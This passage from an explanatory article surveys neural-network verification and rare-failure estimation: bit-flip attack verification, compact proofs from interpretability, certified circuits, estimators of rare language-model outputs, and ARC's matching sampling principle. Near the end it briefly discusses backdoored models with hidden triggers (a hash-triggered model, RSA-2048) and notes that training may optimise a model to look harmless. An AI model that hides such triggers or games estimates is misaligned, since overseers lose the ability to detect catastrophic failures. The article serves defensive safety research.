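The first three steps again relax the adversary, this time by letting it choose any weight in an interval. In the example, the interval from −8/7 to 1/7 contains infinitely many weights, but one bit flip can produce only four of them. Dividing the interval helps because flipping the bit worth −8 changes the weight much more than any other flip does. The exact program in the last step removes the adversary's remaining extra choices, which makes BFAVerifier complete as well as sound.

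Zhang and colleagues tested BFAVerifier on MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, parameters of four to eight bits, and attacks that flip one to four bits. The bounding steps were up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network with DeepPoly, and they proved robustness on a similar number of problems. The exact program settled many of the rest. For most of the tested networks, BFAVerifier proved that no permitted attack succeeds.

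These proofs assume a limit on how many parameters the attacker can change, which is one by default. Zhang and colleagues justify this limit by noting that the most common attack tools typically flip a single bit, and that flipping several takes a great deal of time and rarely works. A limit of one still covers a realistic threat, because flipping a single well-chosen bit is on average enough to attack a quantized network successfully. The limit will have to rise if better tools appear.

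The specification also covers only stored weights and biases. Hardware attacks can change activations while the network is running, and a proof of this specification doesn't cover those faults.

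## Using an explanation of the network to limit the adversary

A verifier lets the adversary set neurons independently because tracking every dependency between them takes too long. Someone who understands a particular network can track just the dependencies that matter. The proof then computes the explained part of the network exactly, and the adversary controls only what the explanation leaves out.

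Suppose training left the small network slightly uneven, with $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x)$ and $y = a - b$. Interval bounds still give $y \le 1$. A person who inspects the weights might explain the network by saying that both neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and cancel. This is nearly true, so write $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + r$, where $r$ is the error in the explanation. Since $0.9x$ differs from $x$ by at most 0.1 and ReLU never magnifies a difference, $r$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Then

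$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - r = -r \le 0.1$$

The adversary can now choose only $r$, which isn't enough to break the limit of 0.4.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on tiny transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLUs. The team trained 151 such models, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They aimed to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which concerns average performance rather than robustness around one input.

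An attention head gives each position a weight and adds up the positions' contributions in proportion to their weights. In these models, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number that is 3 higher gets about 40 times the weight. The head then copies the numbers with high weights into the output scores. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output barely matter.

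Researchers usually test an explanation of a network by replacing everything it leaves out with zeros or averages and checking that the model still works. Gross and colleagues instead set the unexplained parts to the values that hurt accuracy most, a method they call pessimal ablation. They compared 102 proof strategies of three kinds.

The first strategy uses no explanation and runs the model on every input.

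The second proof, called the cubic proof, checks the model on sequences with at most three different numbers. The team proved, for example, that a model gets (12, 50, 31, 7) right if it correctly handles every simpler sequence that keeps 50 as the largest number and 7 as the last, such as (12, 50, 12, 7) and (31, 50, 31, 7). The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order has little effect on the model.

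The other 100 strategies do not go through every triple of numbers. They group all numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst member of the group. They also find the worst effect of the direct path separately, then add it to the rest. The adversary can therefore use one last number in the attention head and a different one in the direct path, although each input has only one.

Moving an average from one function to another can limit how much an adversary gains by choosing the same quantity twice. Suppose the proof needs the lowest value of $f + g$, where $f = 10p$, $g = -10p + q$, $p$ is 0 or 1, and $q$ is −1 or 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately gives $0 - 11 = -11$, because the adversary sets $p$ to 0 in $f$ and to 1 in $g$. The average of $g$ over $q$ is $-10p$. Moving this average from $g$ to $f$ leaves $f = 0$ and $g = q$, so the separate minima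 add up to −1. This method works when one knows that $g$ depends mainly on $p$, and an explanation of the network can provide that knowledge.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Faster than cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
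| Faster than cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |

The last column counts the numbers that the explanation does not determine. With no explanation, the count is $2^{30}$, which is one score for each of the 64 answers on each input.

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Reducing the attention scores to the single pattern "larger numbers get more weight" saved no operations at this size, though it left less unexplained.

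The explanation was more accurate for models whose main attention pattern was stronger relative to the next one. These models tended to get higher certified accuracy from the same proof strategy. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this relative strength accounted for about 41% of the variation. The accuracy bound can therefore serve as a test of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and cites two later papers on the method.

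The main obstacle is noise with no known structure. The attention scores are a product of four matrices. Approximating the whole product by its main pattern causes only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would be faster, but the proof then has to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the certified accuracy worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up. If so, understanding the algorithm won't be enough in networks deeper than their one-layer models, because the adversary can still align the noise around it. They suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of the typical case.

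### Circuits with guarantees

Interpretability researchers often explain a behavior with a circuit, a part of the network that they believe produces the behavior. They test the circuit by running it with every other component held at a fixed value, such as 0 or its average. This test, called patching, checks the circuit only for those fixed values.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits that hold over a whole range of values. Fix an input $x$ and a region $Z$ of other inputs. The circuit processes $x$, while every other component takes the activation it would have on some input $z$ from $Z$. The circuit passes if the output stays close to the network's normal output $f(x)$ whichever $z$ the adversary picks:

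$$\big\|f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = h(z)) - f(x)\big\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in Z$$

Here $h(z)$ stands for the activations outside the circuit on input $z$, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

This adversary has less freedom than one who can set each neuron anywhere in a box. In the original small network, let $x = 0.5$ and let $z$ run from 0.3 to 0.7. If the circuit consists of $a$ alone, then $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so the output stays within 0.2 of its normal value of 0. If the circuit contains neither neuron, both take their values from the same $z$, so $y$ is always 0. An adversary who could set them separately between 0.3 and 0.7 could reach $y = 0.4$. The adversary considered here can therefore make the components outside the circuit inconsistent with the circuit, but not with one another.

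Hadad and colleagues check a circuit by joining two copies of the network. The first copy runs on $z$. The second runs the circuit on $x$ and takes all other activations from the first. α,β-CROWN then bounds how far the second copy's output can move. They search for a circuit by starting with the complete network and removing components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the property.

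The team compared these circuits with ones it found by patching with zeros or averages. The components were single neurons on MNIST and convolutional filters on the other three image tasks. The middle columns give the share of circuits that passed the test over the whole region.

| Task | Patched with zeros | Patched with averages | Certified | Time per certified circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
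| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 176 s |

The certified circuits always reach 100% because the search keeps a removal only if it passes the verifier. They were about as small as the others, averaging 17 neurons on MNIST compared with 20 for patching with zeros. The ordinary methods took less than a second.

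A second guarantee requires the circuit, with the rest of the network fixed at 0, to match the full network on every input in a region. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that the team found by sampling inputs met this requirement. If a circuit meets it, proving a claim about the circuit with a margin of $\delta$ also proves the claim for the network. But the verifier has to analyze the whole network to prove that the circuit matches it, so this saves work only if the same circuit is used in many proofs.

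Removing components one at a time can also stop too early. Two components may cancel each other, so that both can be removed together but neither can be removed alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if the circuit must pass both tests, $Z$ includes the region of inputs, and activations from different inputs in $Z$ can be mixed freely without leaving the reachable set. The small network violates the last condition because it can reach (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not (1, 0). Ties between neurons can therefore keep the theorem from applying, although they help a verifier that can track them.

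### Typical errors in place of worst cases

When many small errors remain unexplained, a worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose $n$ errors add up to $S$, and each is $+e$ or $-e$ with equal probability. In the worst case they all have the same sign and $S = ne$. If they are independent, the products of different errors average to 0, so the average of $S^2$ is $ne^2$ and the typical size of $S$ is

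$$e\sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 errors of size 0.001, the worst case is 10 and the typical size is 0.1. If the network fails when $S$ exceeds 1, no worst-case proof can succeed. Yet under independence, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) puts the probability of failure below

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1^2}{2ne^2}\right) = e^{-50} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, wants to estimate how often a network fails by presuming that unexplained parts are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. This is a version of the statistical dual that Christiano expected in 2018. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls the arguments behind such estimates heuristic explanations and proposes them as a way to avoid the problems with provable guarantees. It also announces a draft by Gabriel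 Wu that applies the idea to the model that finds the largest number.

The original small network shows how an argument can change an estimate. If $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, each neuron is 0 on half the inputs and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the rest. If $a$ and $b$ were independent, $y$ would exceed 0.4 on 19.5% of inputs: 15% where $b$ is off and $a$ is above 0.4, and 4.5% where both are on and $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than 0.4. But both neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so $a$ and $b$ are always equal, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to the correct value, 0.

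The first estimate was too high, but presuming independence can just as easily give an estimate that is too low. An estimate is therefore not a certificate, and it has no fixed position in the chain of inequalities between attack and proof.

### Estimating rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish words, choosing each token independently. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens that a model outputs with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They measured these probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion). The estimators could use only $2^{16}$ runs (65,536), and with plain sampling the token would almost never appear in that many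 runs.

Two of the estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the network output the target token more often, then correct for the alteration. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution counts for a thousandth as much each time it is drawn. One estimator changes the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make the target token more likely.

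The third estimator, quadratic logit decomposition or QLD, presumes independence:

1. Run the model on $n$ inputs and record the activations just before the output scores.
2. Split each set of activations into a part along one direction, chosen to favor the target token, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with this part.
3. Presume that the two parts are independent, and combine every first part with every remainder. This gives $n^2$ synthetic activations.
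4. Report the share of these for which the target token gets the highest score.

With 65,536 runs, step 3 gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect probabilities near $10^{-9}$. Most of these combinations did not occur on any input the model has seen, and some may not occur on any possible input. Like a relaxed adversary, QLD uses internal states without finding inputs that produce them, but it estimates how common bad states are, while the adversary looks for the worst one.

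A fourth, simple estimator fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on guessing the same number for every token. The random walk did best on larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more.

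This ranking depends on how the scoring treats zeros. Importance sampling returns 0 if it never finds a suitable input, and the loss is then infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. Their loss stays finite at 0, so it needs no such adjustment. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned 0, while QLD overestimated the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu attribute QLD's error to the presumption of independence, since two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent.

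Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones and keeps those that come closest to making the model output the target token. It then copies these activations, moves the copies around at random while rejecting moves that take them further from the target than that round's cutoff, and repeats until the model outputs the target. If each of six rounds keeps a tenth of the activations, the estimate is $10^{-6}$. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. The new method's fitted distribution also assumes that the activations' coordinates are independent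 after rescaling. On hexadecimal strings, some of the method's estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution didn't match the extremes of the real one.

These experiments cover single tokens from small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, studies whole answers, but it keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often repeated sampling gives a harmful one. According to Parulekar and Liu, it does this by steering a model's activations toward unsafe answers and then reweighting the sampled answers, which is again importance sampling.

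Importance sampling scored better in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they hope to build on a different approach. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it gets stuck wherever an ordinary attack does. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives the probability of any particular output, $2^{-256}$. The same reasoning applies to Hubinger's model, which is triggered by a hash of all zeros.

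Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. With an estimator like QLD, training could reduce failures even when nobody has found an input that causes them. Latent adversarial training has the same aim. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for such estimates using a hypothetical AI engineering assistant as an example.

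### The matching sampling principle

Mike Winer of ARC, speaking only for himself, describes the matching sampling principle, which now guides much of ARC's research. It is the conjecture that, for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that architecture. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the rule of thumb is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

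Winer's example is the question of whether even or odd numbers of prime factors are more common among the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$. A number scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it scores $-1$. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 516 scores of $+1$ and 484 of $-1$, sampling estimates the average score as $32/1000 = 0.032$ by assuming that the other billion numbers look similar. A mechanistic estimator instead presumes that the scores are independent and average 0. The 1,000 known scores then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is $32/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000003. Mathematicians have proved that the two cases are about equally common, but not that the scores are independent.

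Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give the best evidence for the principle so far. An MLP is a feed-forward network like those in the earlier examples. Their method takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output on random inputs without running any input through it. It describes the activations in each layer with cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. Each layer transforms the cumulants in two steps:

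1. The weights combine the cumulants of the previous layer according to an exact formula.
2. The ReLU changes them in a more complicated way, which the method approximates with the first terms of an infinite series.

This works for wide networks with random weights because each neuron adds up many almost independent values, so the distribution of its input is close to a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, the squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$. For networks of fixed depth with polynomials in place of ReLUs, the team proved that the method can reach high precision with about $n$ times fewer operations than sampling.

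In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method also estimated how often an output neuron exceeds a threshold. For events with a probability around 2 in a million, its relative error was below 30% using about as many operations as 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no such event.

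These networks had random weights, and training gives weights structure that the method doesn't take into account. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates get worse as the weights become less random. They still conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any other estimator if it has the network's training history. They call the conjecture bold because it would mean someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

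ARC's plan is to turn such an estimator into a training method. Developers would follow the training process, note each new structure as it forms, use it to correct the estimate of how often the model causes a catastrophe, and train the model until this estimate is low enough. Winer lists what is still missing:

- Estimators exist for only some kinds of computation, and nobody has a reliable way to find structure or to feed it into them.
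- The methods need a mathematical description of the inputs, but for a chatbot there is only a collection of examples. Winer thinks that sampling is acceptable here, because nothing has optimized the world's questions to look harmless, whereas training may have optimized the model to do so.
- Someone has to define what counts as a good or catastrophic outcome. He considers this the most neglected part.

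A further, optional tool would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has yet turned that idea into a precise conjecture.

### Structure that an estimate misses

An estimator can badly underestimate the risk if it assumes errors are independent when they have a hidden connection. In the earlier example of 10,000 errors of size 0.001, if a hidden switch makes all the errors positive on one input in a million, they sum to 10 on those inputs and the network fails. The true failure rate is then about one in a million, not $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

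Checking the errors in pairs would hardly help. The switch gives each pair a correlation of about one millionth, which raises the typical size of the sum from 0.1 to about 0.1005. An estimator that tracks averages and covariances would still give a failure probability of practically zero. A rare trigger like the factors of RSA-2048 could connect parts of a model in this way.

A sound verifier that ignores a relationship between neurons errs in the opposite direction, toward false alarms. This difference matters more when a developer trains a model to lower an estimate, because the resulting model may fail less often, or its failures may depend on structure that the estimator does not account for.

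ARC replies that independence is only the starting assumption. If it doesn't hold, there must be a reason, and someone who knows the reason can give it to the estimator as advice. In the example, the advice would be that one switch controls all the errors. The estimator could then treat the switch separately and arrive at one in a million. ARC bases this on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that behavior that would be very unlikely by chance always has a structural explanation.

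Even if that is true, someone has to find the explanation. The obfuscation theorem of Christiano and colleagues implies that this can be infeasible for a finished network, even with full access to its weights. ARC therefore wants to watch the structure form during training, when it may still be visible. This gets around the difficulty only if developers can recognize the structure and express it in a form the estimator can use. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".
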